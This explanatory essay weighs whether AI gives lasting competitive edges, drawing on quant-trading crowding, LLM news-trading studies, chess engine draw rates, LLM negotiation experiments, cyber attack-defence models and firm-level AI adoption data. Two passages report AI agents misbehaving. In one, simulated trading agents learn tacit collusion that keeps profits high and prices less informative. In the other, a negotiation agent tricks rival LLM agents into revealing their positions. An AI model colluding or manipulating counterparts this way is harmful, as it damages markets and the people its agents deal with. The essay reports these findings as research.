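Most automated trading is much less certain to make money than latency arbitrage. Robert Mercer, a former co-head of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, said the firm was right 50.75% of the time, which was enough to make billions. A small edge can reliably make money over many independent bets, but only as long as rivals don't remove it.

In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple contrarian strategy that each day buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. It makes money if the previous day's movements partly reverse. Before trading costs, its average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% a day in 2007, so an investor needed more than ten times the position to earn the same amount.

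Funds can take larger positions through *leverage*, trading with borrowed money or borrowed shares, but this multiplies losses as well as gains. In early August 2007, according to Khandani and Lo's reconstruction, at least one large fund sold its holdings in a hurry. The sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and when the seller bought back the shares it had bet against, their prices rose. Other funds then lost money on both the shares they owned and those they had bet against, and cut their own positions, which moved prices further. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, point out that the funds had no formal connection. Losses spread between them only through market prices.

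The simulated strategy lost 1.2% on Tuesday 7 August, 2.8% on Wednesday and 2.9% on Thursday, then made 5.9% on Friday. A fund that had bought $4 of shares and bet against another $4 for every dollar of its own would have lost about a quarter of its money by Thursday evening. If it had kept its positions, Friday's recovery would have left it about 7% down for the week, but if its lenders had made it sell on Thursday, the loss would have been permanent. The danger came from *crowding*, in which many traders follow similar strategies, so their returns shrink and their losses coincide.

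Copying by rivals was not the only possible cause of the falling return. In 2001, American exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar, which narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. Some of the simulated profit had probably come from prices bouncing across that gap. Khandani and Lo inferred their account of August 2007 from the pattern of returns and could not see what the funds held.

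### Why returns shrink without vanishing

Academic journals provide a better test of what happens when rivals learn a trading strategy, because the date of publication is known. R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 patterns that researchers had found helped predict share returns. According to Interactive Brokers' summary, the returns from trading on these patterns were 26% lower after the period the original researchers had studied, and 58% lower after publication.

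Some of the fall would have happened even if nobody had read the papers. Researchers who search through a lot of data find some patterns that are partly due to luck, and that part doesn't last. The 26% drop reflects both this effect and any early trading by people who already knew of the pattern. McLean and Pontiff estimate that trading by people who had read the research caused the further drop of 32 percentage points. Since the 97 patterns became public in different years, a general change in the market cannot easily explain a decline that follows each one's publication. This is stronger evidence than a simple trend, but weaker than an experiment. McLean and Pontiff also found that portfolios built on published patterns moved more closely together, as one would expect if the same people were trading them.

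On average, 42% of the original return survived. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained why competition cannot remove such returns completely. If prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, research would earn nothing and nobody would pay for it. But without research, prices could not reflect that information. Enough mispricing therefore has to remain to repay the cost of finding it.

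Suppose analysing company news costs a fund $1 million a year and earns it $3 million. Other funds will start doing the same until each can expect to earn only about $1 million from it. If AI cuts the cost to $100,000, more funds will join in and those earnings will fall towards $100,000. A fund that still spends $1 million on analysts for the same information will then lose money, while one that can do the work for $20,000 will make a profit of about $80,000. Cheaper AI therefore reduces what information is worth to a typical investor, but an investor with lower costs than the rest still profits from the difference.

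The argument doesn't determine how large the remaining returns should be. Investors may also earn some of the surviving 42% for taking risks, in which case that part could persist even if information were free.

### Language models that read the news

Language models made it very easy to classify news by its likely effect on share prices. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked models whether each headline about a company was good, bad or neutral for its share price. The headlines covered 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024. The training data for the version of ChatGPT they tested ended before that period, so the model could not have memorised how share prices then moved.

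A stock's price usually reacts before a trader can act on the headline, so the trader profits only if the price keeps moving in the same direction. Buying shares in companies with good overnight news and betting against those with bad news returned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs. Larger models did better by *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of the returns. The ratio over the period was 2.97 for GPT-4 and 1.66 for GPT-3.5, while most of the simplest models lost money. The American stock market has historically had a ratio of around 0.4 or 0.5.

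Traders' edge depended on how hard the news was to interpret. Earnings reports and clinical trial results were easy to understand, so prices moved to the right level almost at once and left little for GPT-4 to exploit. Prices adjusted more slowly to news such as insiders trading their own company's shares, where GPT-4 also had one of its largest advantages over GPT-3.5.

The Sharpe ratio of the ChatGPT strategy fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang call this "suggestive" evidence that language models were making prices more efficient, but nobody has isolated the cause of the decline. The timing fits only in part, because the largest drop, between 2021 and 2022, came almost entirely before OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public at the end of November 2022. Some funds may already have been using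 earlier language models, but the 2021 figure also covers just one quarter and may have been unusually high.

Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, looked at a much longer period, with 6.7 million Reuters articles from 1996 to 2022. They used a language model to turn each article into a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. They then removed whatever they could have predicted from known facts about the company, such as its size and profitability, and used the remainder to choose a new portfolio each month. Its Sharpe ratio was 3.1, more than double the 1.4 of the best of 132 other known patterns. Results with other language models ranged widely:

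| Language model | Parameters | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 1.5 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 2.1 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 | 405 billion | 4.1 |

Nobody could have earned these returns, because the better models did not exist for most of the period. The simulation in effect gives one investor in 1996 a modern language model to trade with against people who have none. It therefore measures the value of being the only one with the technology. The table does not show what the largest model would earn against rivals who also had it.

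A modern model might also have an unfair advantage if its training data covered what later happened to the companies. Didisheim and colleagues checked this with a series of small models, each trained only on text available at the time. Their portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.63, against 1.61 for an identical model trained on text up to 2022, so knowledge of the future made no noticeable difference. The researchers say the ratio dropped from 3.1 because these small models are weaker.

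The main portfolio's Sharpe ratio, measured over five years at a time, fell after 2018 from nearly 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5. Google introduced BERT, a language model, in 2018, and Didisheim and colleagues think asset managers' use of language models probably caused the decline. But they also observe that the portfolio's cumulative return does not appear to fade late in the period. The data end a month after ChatGPT's release, too early to show the effect of the models most people now use.

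*The Information Content of News Embeddings* (He, 2026) questions whether such strategies profit from slow reactions to news at all. With the Llama 2 model, even articles more than three years old helped to predict returns over long periods. Much of the predictability came from information about the company that had appeared in earlier coverage. The articles may predict returns partly by identifying the kinds of company that tend to earn high returns, and faster reading by rivals would not necessarily remove that pattern.

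Studies are mixed on whether a trader can still profit from a widely available model. Zarattini and Barbon (2025) used ChatGPT to improve a momentum strategy, which buys shares that have recently risen, by asking it whether recent news about each company supported a further rise. The improved strategy beat the ordinary one even in the period after the model's training data ended. However, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) concludes that AI agents that trade on their own earn the return that comes from rising and falling with the market and do not beat it. Sceptics would predict roughly this result for a tool that anyone can use.

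### Do investors with the same AI make the same trades?

If many funds rely on a few similar models, the crowding of 2007 could return on a larger scale. American regulators require large investment managers to list their shareholdings every quarter on Form 13F, so researchers can check whether portfolios are becoming more alike. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) did this for managers with at least $500 million. Its measure of similarity is 0 if two managers own none of the same shares and 1 if they hold the same shares in the same proportions. The average was 0.089 from mid-2013 to September 2016 and 0.100 from then to the end of 2022. It reached 0.131 in mid-2020, during the COVID-19 crisis.

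The increase is real but small, and the study doesn't establish whether AI caused it. It only compares the periods before and after a date that matches the first wave of deep learning in asset management. In the same years, more money went into index funds, and a few technology companies came to make up a much larger share of the American market. Either change would make portfolios more alike. Form 13F also omits bets against shares, which were half of the problem in August 2007.

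A comparison between managers who adopted AI and managers who did not would be more convincing. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) makes this comparison, but with simulated portfolios. The paper generated them to match some statistical features of real filings and set the level of AI adoption itself. Its section on "13F evidence" reports that similarity rose by 58% among the simulated institutions that used AI and by 19% among the others. This difference illustrates the paper's theory and is not evidence about real investors.

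Aldridge and Krawciw offer another simulation, in which two AI traders respond partly to the same public signal. The chance that both lose money in the same period rises from 39.2% in calm markets to 79.3% in a crisis. The researchers chose the settings to produce these figures. Most of the increase comes from their assumption that each trader's own chance of losing rises from 60% to 85%, rather than from crowding. Two unrelated traders with those chances would both lose 36% of the time in calm markets and 72% in a crisis, so the shared signal adds only about three percentage points in calm markets and seven in a crisis.

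Similar AI systems could also keep profits high instead of competing them away. Aldridge and Krawciw describe work by Dou and colleagues on simulated traders that learn by trial and error. These traders came to earn more than they would under normal competition, although they had not been told to cooperate and could not communicate. In some cases, each learned to hold back because aggressive trading would set off a price war. In others, a bias in how they learned made them all too cautious. Either way, they made less use of their information, and prices became less informative. The sceptics assume that comparable rivals will compete, but these simulated traders partly stopped competing.

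### What large funds still have

When everyone can use the same model, the cost of trading can decide who profits from it. Suppose a fund follows Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy, buying some stocks and betting an equal amount against others, and replaces all its positions every day. For every dollar it has on each side, it trades four dollars a day, two to close the old positions and two to open the new ones. If trading costs 0.1% of the amount traded, the fund spends 0.4% a day to earn 0.34% before costs. A firm that pays only 0.02% spends 0.08% and keeps 0.26%. Lopez-Lira and Tang say that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers (firms that continually offer to buy and sell), could use the strategy in practice.

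Better data can matter more than a better model. When Didisheim and colleagues gave the same language model news from different sources, the Sharpe ratio was 2.3 with articles that Reuters had collected from other providers, 3.1 with Reuters' own reporting and 3.7 with Dow Jones Newswires. The gap between the worst and best sources was larger than the gap between the smallest and largest Llama 3 models. The comparison is inexact because the collections differ in size and the Dow Jones data end a year earlier. But it suggests that a fund with a good news feed and a small model could do as well as one with a poor feed and a much larger model.

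Capital helps a fund survive losses that would make a rival sell. Human managers at Situational Awareness, a hedge fund founded by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, bet heavily on companies supplying the AI boom. Aldridge and Krawciw collect press reports of what happened to the fund in July 2026. It had grown to about $45 billion, with positions in public markets worth up to four times the money behind them. When AI-related shares fell sharply, its lenders demanded more cash, and it sold its entire portfolio of public shares at a discount to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. The fund's assets fell to about $10 billion within weeks, although it was still well ahead for the year. Citadel could buy at a discount because it had cash when Situational Awareness needed it, and better forecasts could not have given the fund that cash in time.

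## When both sides use strong AI, does the better system still win?

Chess results can show whether the better AI wins, because everyone knows which engine (chess-playing program) played each game. The best engines are far stronger than any human, and anyone can get one. In financial markets, funds keep their software secret, so we can't tell from market records whether the fund with the better AI made the money.

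### Chess near its ceiling

Correspondence chess players have days to consider each move and may consult engines, so everyone competing in the world championship has superhuman help. The table shows how often games in recent finals were drawn. The figures for the first eight finals come from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, and the figure for the last comes from *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025).

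| Final | Games | Draws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| 26th | 136 | 112 | 82% |
| 27th | 136 | 120 | 88% |
| 28th | 136 | 116 | 85% |
| 29th | 136 | 123 | 90% |
| 30th | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 31st | 136 | 121 | 89% |
| 32nd | 136 | 119 | 88% |
| 33rd | 136 | 126 | 93% |

Real wins are even rarer than the last two rows suggest. In the 32nd final, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, one player lost 13 of the 17 games that had a winner. Of the 120 games that didn't involve that player, 116 were draws. The 33rd final ran from November 2022 to August 2025 and ended with ten players sharing the title. Its only ten wins came about because a former world champion died during the event.

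Before chess engines were strong, the best player in a correspondence championship could win by a wide margin. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd on a tie-break, with two wins and fourteen draws. Edwards had very powerful computers, but in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) he denies that they decided the title and credits long-term human plans in positions that engines handled badly. Even if he is right, the human contribution produced at most two wins in sixteen games.

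Elo ratings stop working as they should when both players are close to perfect play. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) examined 149,731 correspondence games between players exactly 50 points apart and found that draws became more likely as the pair's average strength rose. The Elo formula gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 57% in all of these games. But if 90% of games are draws, a player who wins all the rest still scores only 55%. A 50-point lead is therefore a smaller advantage between two very strong players than between two ordinary ones.

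Human chess players can't use engines during an ordinary tournament game, but they train with them. In autumn 2020, neural networks made the free engines much stronger. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) found that the draw rate in classical (slow) chess soon rose by about four percentage points, while the distribution of players' ratings hardly changed. The paper's explanation is that everybody improved, so a given rating now represents stronger play. The COVID-19 pandemic was disrupting tournaments at the same time, so the timing alone doesn't prove that engines were the cause.

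### Why engine tournaments start from lopsided positions

*Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) puts the draw rate at around 65–75% among elite humans and 95% among top engines. With that many draws, a tournament between engines takes a very long time to identify the best one. The organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) therefore make the engines start from openings that already favour one side. According to the African Chess Confederation, the engines play each opening twice, swapping sides for the second game.

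A lopsided opening produces more wins because it starts the game close to the boundary between a draw and a loss. A strong engine can make several slightly inferior moves from the normal starting position and still draw, but one such move may lose from a difficult position. If the organisers choose an opening so lopsided that both engines win with the favoured side, each wins once and the pair of games doesn't show which engine is better.

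With these openings, fewer than half of the games are drawn. In the 2025 final of TCEC season 28, Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero by 36 wins to 21 with 43 draws, according to *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). The previous season's final had 35 wins, 18 losses and 47 draws. TCEC's account of the season 19 final shows the effect of the openings within a single match. The engines were level as late as game 51. Then the openings became more unbalanced, Stockfish turned more of its good positions into wins than Leela did, and it won the match 54.5–45.5.

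Stockfish keeps winning the TCEC chess engine championship by small margins. Leela lost the finals of seasons 23 to 28 with scores between 41.5 and 48 out of 100 (Blass, 2026, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*). In season 29 Stockfish beat a newer engine, Reckless, 59–41, and Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* counts this as its twelfth season title in a row. The engines behind it are getting closer to one another in strength. After season 28, Chessdom reported that at least six engines could now compete for a place in the final, where three used to dominate.

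The organisers made a small lead worth more without changing the engines, whereas Budish and colleagues proposed making a small lead worth less in trading. In *ICCF tries to value draws*, a forum discussion Uski started among correspondence players, another member pointed to a new high-level event with TCEC-style openings and said that otherwise all the games would be draws. The argument from chess that near-equal AI systems will reach a stalemate therefore holds only for contests that start level and allow draws. In Hex, which has no draws, a lead in compute remained an advantage until play was perfect.

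### Can an unusual style beat a better player?

A weaker player sometimes wins because its style works well against a particular opponent's, much as paper beats rock without being stronger overall. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) examines how often this can happen at different levels of skill. It represents a game as a spinning top, where height is strength and width is how many strategies of about that strength beat each other in cycles. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at its upper tip, which means that these cycles involve many strategies at middling skill but few at the highest.

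The researchers tested the picture on nine games, among them noughts and crosses, Connect Four and a tiny 3×3 version of Go. For a typical game they built about 1,000 players of varying strength, mostly by changing how far ahead the players searched, and recorded the results of all the pairings. They then sorted the players into layers:

1. Find the mixture of players that no other player can beat on average.
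2. Remove the players in that mixture, which form the first and strongest layer.
3. Repeat with whoever is left until nobody remains.

The real games had many players in the middle layers and few in the strongest. An unusual style can therefore beat a better player at an intermediate level, but near the top, skill mostly decides the result. This favours the stronger system, since a slightly weaker rival can't rely on surprise. The evidence comes largely from small games and a sample of possible players, so the finding that there are fewer players near the top is partly an extrapolation for full-size chess or Go.

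Colonel Blotto, a game that theorists invented, behaves differently. Two commanders secretly divide equal armies among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each field. With 12 soldiers each and three fields, a 6–6–0 split beats 4–4–4 on two fields, 8–2–2 beats 6–6–0, and 4–4–4 beats 8–2–2. Any fixed plan loses to some other plan, so a good player has to be unpredictable. In Blotto, Czarnecki and colleagues found that the layers keep getting larger towards the top, because stronger play requires mixing more strategies.

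That limits what superior intelligence can achieve. A commander who chooses at random in exactly the right proportions will at least break even on average against any opponent with an equal army, however clever. Once a rival has learned those proportions, a commander can gain a lasting advantage only by bringing more soldiers.

### Bargaining between unequal agents

A price negotiation has no equivalent of a drawn game, since a slightly better bargainer can get a slightly better price. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over 50 real products (cars, houses and electronics). Each model acted as both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with five different buyer budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations.

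The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was selling, the best buyer's average discount was only 2.6 percentage points larger than the worst buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was buying, a change of seller moved the discount by up to 14.9 points. Zhu and colleagues also compared mismatched pairs with a level contest, in which the strong model DeepSeek-R1 was on both sides, using 39 cases that all the pairs had completed:

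| Buyer | Seller | Average discount | Price against the level contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |

The paper describes the last result as the seller earning 14% less, but 14% is the fall in price, and the profit must have fallen by more. If a product lists at $100 and costs the seller $70, a fall in price from $94 to $81 cuts the profit from $24 to $11.

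Some of these losses came from blunders. Qwen2.5-7B overspent most often, exceeding its user's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers revealed a generous budget early and paid more than the list price. A model only slightly behind its rival would make few such mistakes, so the experiment is better evidence about large gaps between models than about small ones.

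Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a closer test with real belongings. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received $100 and a Claude agent to buy and sell for them in an office marketplace. Claude first interviewed them about what they had, what they wanted and how their agent should behave, and then the agents traded without human intervention. The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees honoured the 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, that agents made in one of the all-Opus markets.

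Across all 782 deals in the four markets, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each effect was roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. In one pair of deals, with the same buyer and seller, a broken folding bicycle sold for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

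People with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Someone who sees only the final price can't tell what a better agent would have got. Markets may therefore be slow to correct the gap, because customers who don't feel disadvantaged have little reason to switch agents.

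### The same model with better instructions

An MIT competition removed the difference between models by running every negotiating agent on GPT-4o-mini. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, asked 253 people to write the agents' instructions. The agents met in a round robin of about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, gives a later total of more than 180,000.

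The results differed greatly between agents. Those with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals, while those with domineering instructions got better terms in the deals they did reach. The overall winner was instructed to analyse both sides' priorities and set a walk-away price before negotiating. It ranked in the 99th percentile for the joint value of its deals and the 93rd for the share it kept. The agent that claimed most for itself tricked its counterparts into revealing their bargaining positions, exploiting a weakness of language models that a person would be less likely to have. The overall winner's instructions included protection against this.

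Instructions made little difference in *Project Deal*, where people who asked for aggressive bargaining did no better than the rest once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. This is probably because Anthropic's volunteers put less effort into their instructions than the MIT contestants did. The volunteers said what they wanted in an interview of under ten minutes, whereas the contestants tested and revised their instructions over several rounds for prizes. *PieArena* (2026) also found that models below the frontier negotiated much better with extra software to guide the agent. Someone with a slightly worse model can therefore make up some of the difference by using it well, at least until the other side does the same.

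### What happens when both sides upgrade?

*Project Deal* suggests that the price barely changes when both sides switch from Haiku to Opus. It rises by $2.68 when the seller switches and falls by $2.45 when the buyer then switches too, a net increase of 23 cents. This estimate assumes that the two effects add up, and Anthropic never ran a market with only Haiku agents.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tried all four combinations of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini, as part of a study of 9,840 negotiations. A buyer and a supplier had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand would be. The table shows the buyer's share of the joint profit.

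| | Seller uses GPT-5-mini | Seller uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 37.9% |

Each side does better by upgrading, whether or not the other does. The buyer gains 10.4 points against a weak seller and 2.7 against a strong one, while the seller gains 6.7 points against a weak buyer and 14.4 against a strong one. If both upgrade, the buyer's share is four points lower than if neither had. Both firms then pay for the better model, and either would lose share by going back to the weaker one alone.

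But upgrades can also increase the total profit that the two sides divide. Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, usually with the same model on both sides. Pairs from the weakest tier captured 91.0% of the largest possible joint profit, the middle tier 96.4% and the top tier 98.9%. In the weakest tier, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one party, while none did in the top tier. This absolute benefit remains when everyone has the better model, but it shrinks as models improve, since a pair that already captures 98.9% has almost nothing left to gain.

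The stronger models took an average of 3.25 rounds of offers to agree, against 2.75 for the weakest. Where delay is expensive, the loss from extra rounds can outweigh the gain from better terms. With a penalty for each extra round, Alibaba's top model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 50.8% of the possible profit when it bargained with itself, less than any of the weakest-tier models did.

Being the better model overall didn't guarantee a larger share of the profit against another company's model, so general capability seems to be an unreliable guide to bargaining strength. Although all three companies' top models were strong, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67% of the profit as a buyer against the other two, while Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller. Gemini opened with aggressive demands, and Qwen conceded easily.

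The agents' position also mattered. The researchers told each agent how costly delay was for its side. In the tests with the two OpenAI models, buyers got about 67% when they could better afford to wait and 26% when the seller could. That is a difference of roughly 40 points, while swapping which side had the better model made a difference of 17. Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in how agents divided the profit, but all the factors in that analysis together explained only about 15% of the total variation.

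### Attackers and defenders with the same AI

Buyers and sellers do similar work, so the same upgrade gives them similar help. In computer security, an attacker needs one way in, while a defender has to protect everything without interrupting the service. Bono compares what a little more AI would do for each side. If *q* is the chance of a successful attack, *a* the amount of AI the attacker uses and *d* the amount the defender uses, the ratio is

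$$R = \frac{\partial q/\partial a}{-\,\partial q/\partial d}$$

The top is how much the attacker's next unit of AI raises the chance of a breach, and the bottom is how much the defender's next unit lowers it. When *R* is below 1, the next unit does more for the defender. Let *h* be the strength of the attack and *δ* what each unit of defensive AI contributes. More attacking AI raises *h* and lowers *δ*. In the ratio-form contest this gives

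$$R = \frac{h'}{h}\cdot\frac{1+\delta d}{\delta} + \frac{|\delta'|}{\delta}\,d$$

where *h′* and *δ′* are the changes in *h* and *δ* per unit of attacking AI. The first term comes from stronger attacks. The second comes from undermining defences already in place, so it is zero when there are none and grows as the defender adds more.

Suppose that $h = \sqrt{1+a}$ and $\delta = 1/(1+a/2)$, and that attacks succeed 50% of the time before either side has AI. *R* is then 0.5, so a first unit of AI would help the defender twice as much as the attacker. When each side has one unit, *R* is 0.96, so that advantage has almost gone, and the chance of a breach is 46%. If the defender then goes up to four units, *R* rises to 2.7 but the chance of a breach falls to 28%. *R* can therefore be high, meaning that the attacker would gain more from the next unit, even when the defender is well ahead.

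Nobody has measured these quantities for real systems, so Bono's model can't show whether AI favours attack or defence. It does show that the answer could depend on whether defenders share what they learn. An organisation with many possible entry points has to spread its defences thinly. In the model, the number of entry points stops mattering if a warning at one helps to protect all the others, but if warnings don't carry over, the protection at each point shrinks towards nothing as the number of entry points grows.

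Bono also argues, without a formal proof, that firms will spend too much on their own defences and too little on sharing warnings. A firm that becomes harder to attack than its neighbours may only divert attackers to them, and it loses that advantage when the neighbours catch up. Shared warnings, by contrast, make all the firms safer.

Timing matters too. As Bono points out, attackers can adapt immediately, but defenders who discover a flaw have to turn the discovery into a change that won't break anything. Suppose both sides use the same model to look for the same flaw, each with a constant daily chance of finding it, and that the search takes ten days on average. Testing and installing a fix takes the defender another *T* days. If the defender finds flaws at a rate of *m* per day and the attacker at a rate of *n*, the chance that the fix is in place before the attacker finds the flaw is

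$$\frac{m}{m+n}\,e^{-nT}$$

| | Chance that the fix comes first |
|---|---|
| Same model, five-day fix | 30% |
| Defender's model searches twice as fast, five-day fix | 40% |
| Same model, one-day fix | 45% |
| Both search ten times as fast, five-day fix | 0.3% |

In this example, the defender gains more from installing fixes quickly than from having a model twice as fast as the attacker's. When both sides get the same tenfold improvement, the defender's chances fall sharply, because the search now takes one day but the fix still takes five days.

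A head start for the defender reverses the result. If the defender begins searching ten days before the attacker can, the chance of fixing the flaw in time rises from 70% to 99.7% when both search ten times as fast. A software company can get that head start by running the model on its own code before releasing it, but for software already in use, the attacker may have started first.

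## If every firm can buy the same AI, what still separates them?

Most firms rent AI from the same handful of developers instead of building their own, so two rival banks can use the same model at the same price. If one still does better, the difference has to come from how it uses the model or from something else it has.

### The tests for a lasting advantage

In 1991 the management scholar Jay Barney argued that a resource gives a firm a lasting advantage only if it is valuable and rare, and competitors can't copy it or find a substitute. A delivery company's lorries are valuable, and it would go out of business without them, but its rivals can buy the same ones, so the lorries don't make it more profitable than its rivals.

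The writer Nicholas Carr made a similar argument about information technology in *IT Doesn't Matter*, a 2003 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. He compared computers with railways and electricity, which gave early users an edge until everybody had them. After that, a firm could still lose money by managing its technology badly but could hardly get ahead by owning it. Carr advised companies to spend less and let others try new technology first.

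MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage* applies the same tests to AI and argues that it is valuable but neither rare nor hard to copy. According to the essay, none of the things that might keep AI scarce will last. Hardware gets cheaper, researchers publish their methods, universities train more specialists, and small models soon match much larger old ones. Private data protects its owner best, but the essay predicts that models will need less and less of it. Its main example is a group of startups selling AI therapy. They all build on similar models, so their AI therapists perform about equally well, and the lasting profits go to whichever company is best at reaching patients.

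The essay uses the term *residual heterogeneity* for a company's ability to do something that isn't accessible to everyone else. It predicts that human creativity will provide this, arguing that AI recombines existing patterns and can't go far beyond them. AI's recent solutions to open problems in mathematics make that limit hard to believe. But the argument doesn't depend on the limit, because if AI is creative too, every firm can rent the same creativity.

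The usual answer is that AI raises the value of things that rivals can't rent, such as data, capital, customers and a well-run organisation. Suppose two shopping websites, one with 10 million customers and one with 100,000, each pay $50,000 a year for a model that recommends products. If the model earns each site an extra $1 per customer, the large site gains $9.95 million after paying for the model and the small one gains $50,000. Barney's tests still hold, since the customers are the scarce resource, but the same purchase has made the firms much less equal. Large investment funds benefited similarly from their cheap trading and better data.

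AI can also supply what a firm lacks. If a small firm without lawyers can get good contracts from a model, a large firm's legal department is less of an advantage. So the gap between firms can grow or shrink, depending on whether AI mainly adds to the leaders' strengths or supplies what the others are missing.

### Large firms gained first

In early evidence, firms that invested more in AI grew faster. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) measured American public companies' investment in AI by counting their employees with AI skills. The study used the job histories of 535 million people and checked the results against 180 million job adverts. Between 2010 and 2018, firms whose share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more than average had 19.5% more growth in sales and 18.1% more in employment.

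Babina and colleagues found that firms that hired AI specialists had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, and that their extra growth came two to three years after the investment, so earlier growth probably doesn't explain the hiring. They also looked at firms that had long recruited from universities with strong AI research. When demand for specialists took off, these firms could hire them more easily, and the resulting investment also predicted growth. Together, these findings make it fairly likely that AI caused some of the growth.

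Firms that were already large gained much more than small ones. In industries that invested one standard deviation more in AI, the largest firm's share of sales rose by an extra 1.4 percentage points. Total sales in those industries rose too, so the leaders' growth did not come only from taking rivals' customers. The firms grew by launching more products, and their sales per worker did not increase.

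These findings support the reply to Barney's argument, but they come from a period when firms could not all buy the same AI. A company that wanted AI often had to recruit scarce specialists, and the study measures AI by counting those specialists.

Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, repeated the industry analysis with job adverts, extended it to 2025, and found a different pattern in the later data. The table shows the changes associated with a one-standard-deviation larger increase in the share of adverts for AI jobs. The *markup* is how far a firm's prices exceed its production costs.

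| | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of industry sales | +8.1 points | +0.1 points |
| Average markup | +5% | +4% |

The first figure is much larger than Babina and colleagues' estimate for the same years, perhaps because Firooz and colleagues studied 88 industries instead of 275 and used job adverts instead of job histories. The link between AI and concentration disappeared in the second period, as AI was spreading faster. This would fit with AI no longer favouring the leaders once other firms could get it, although the pandemic also disrupted many industries in those years.

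Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which firms must pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, for example to retrain staff and reorganise work. If adoption costs $100,000 and saves 2% of a firm's expenses, it pays only for firms that spend more than $5 million. As AI improves, these large firms use more of it and take customers from the rest. If the cost of adoption falls to $10,000, it also pays for smaller firms that spend more than $500,000, and they start to win customers back.

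In the model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. A Census Bureau survey found that about 18% of American businesses used it in the winter of 2025–26, so Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall as adoption continues. Concentration in the model rises and then falls even when firms can improve the AI with their own data, but the researchers chose an illustrative value for how much that data matters rather than measuring it.

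It is hard to say how far past the peak the economy is. In Firooz and colleagues' model, fitted to American data, adoption is 15.2%, almost exactly at the turning point. But a survey of senior executives in four countries found that about 70% of firms were actively using AI, so the answer also depends on who is asked and what counts as use.

Markups continued to rise with AI investment even after the link with concentration had disappeared. Suppose a product costs $8 to make and sells for $10. If AI cuts the cost to $7 and the price falls to $9.50, customers pay less, but the markup rises from 25% to 36%. The rising markups suggest that competition will not pass all the savings on to customers. They don't prove that profits rose, because they compare sales only with direct production costs. A firm that replaced production staff with software and recorded the software as overheads would show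 a higher markup even if it earned no more.

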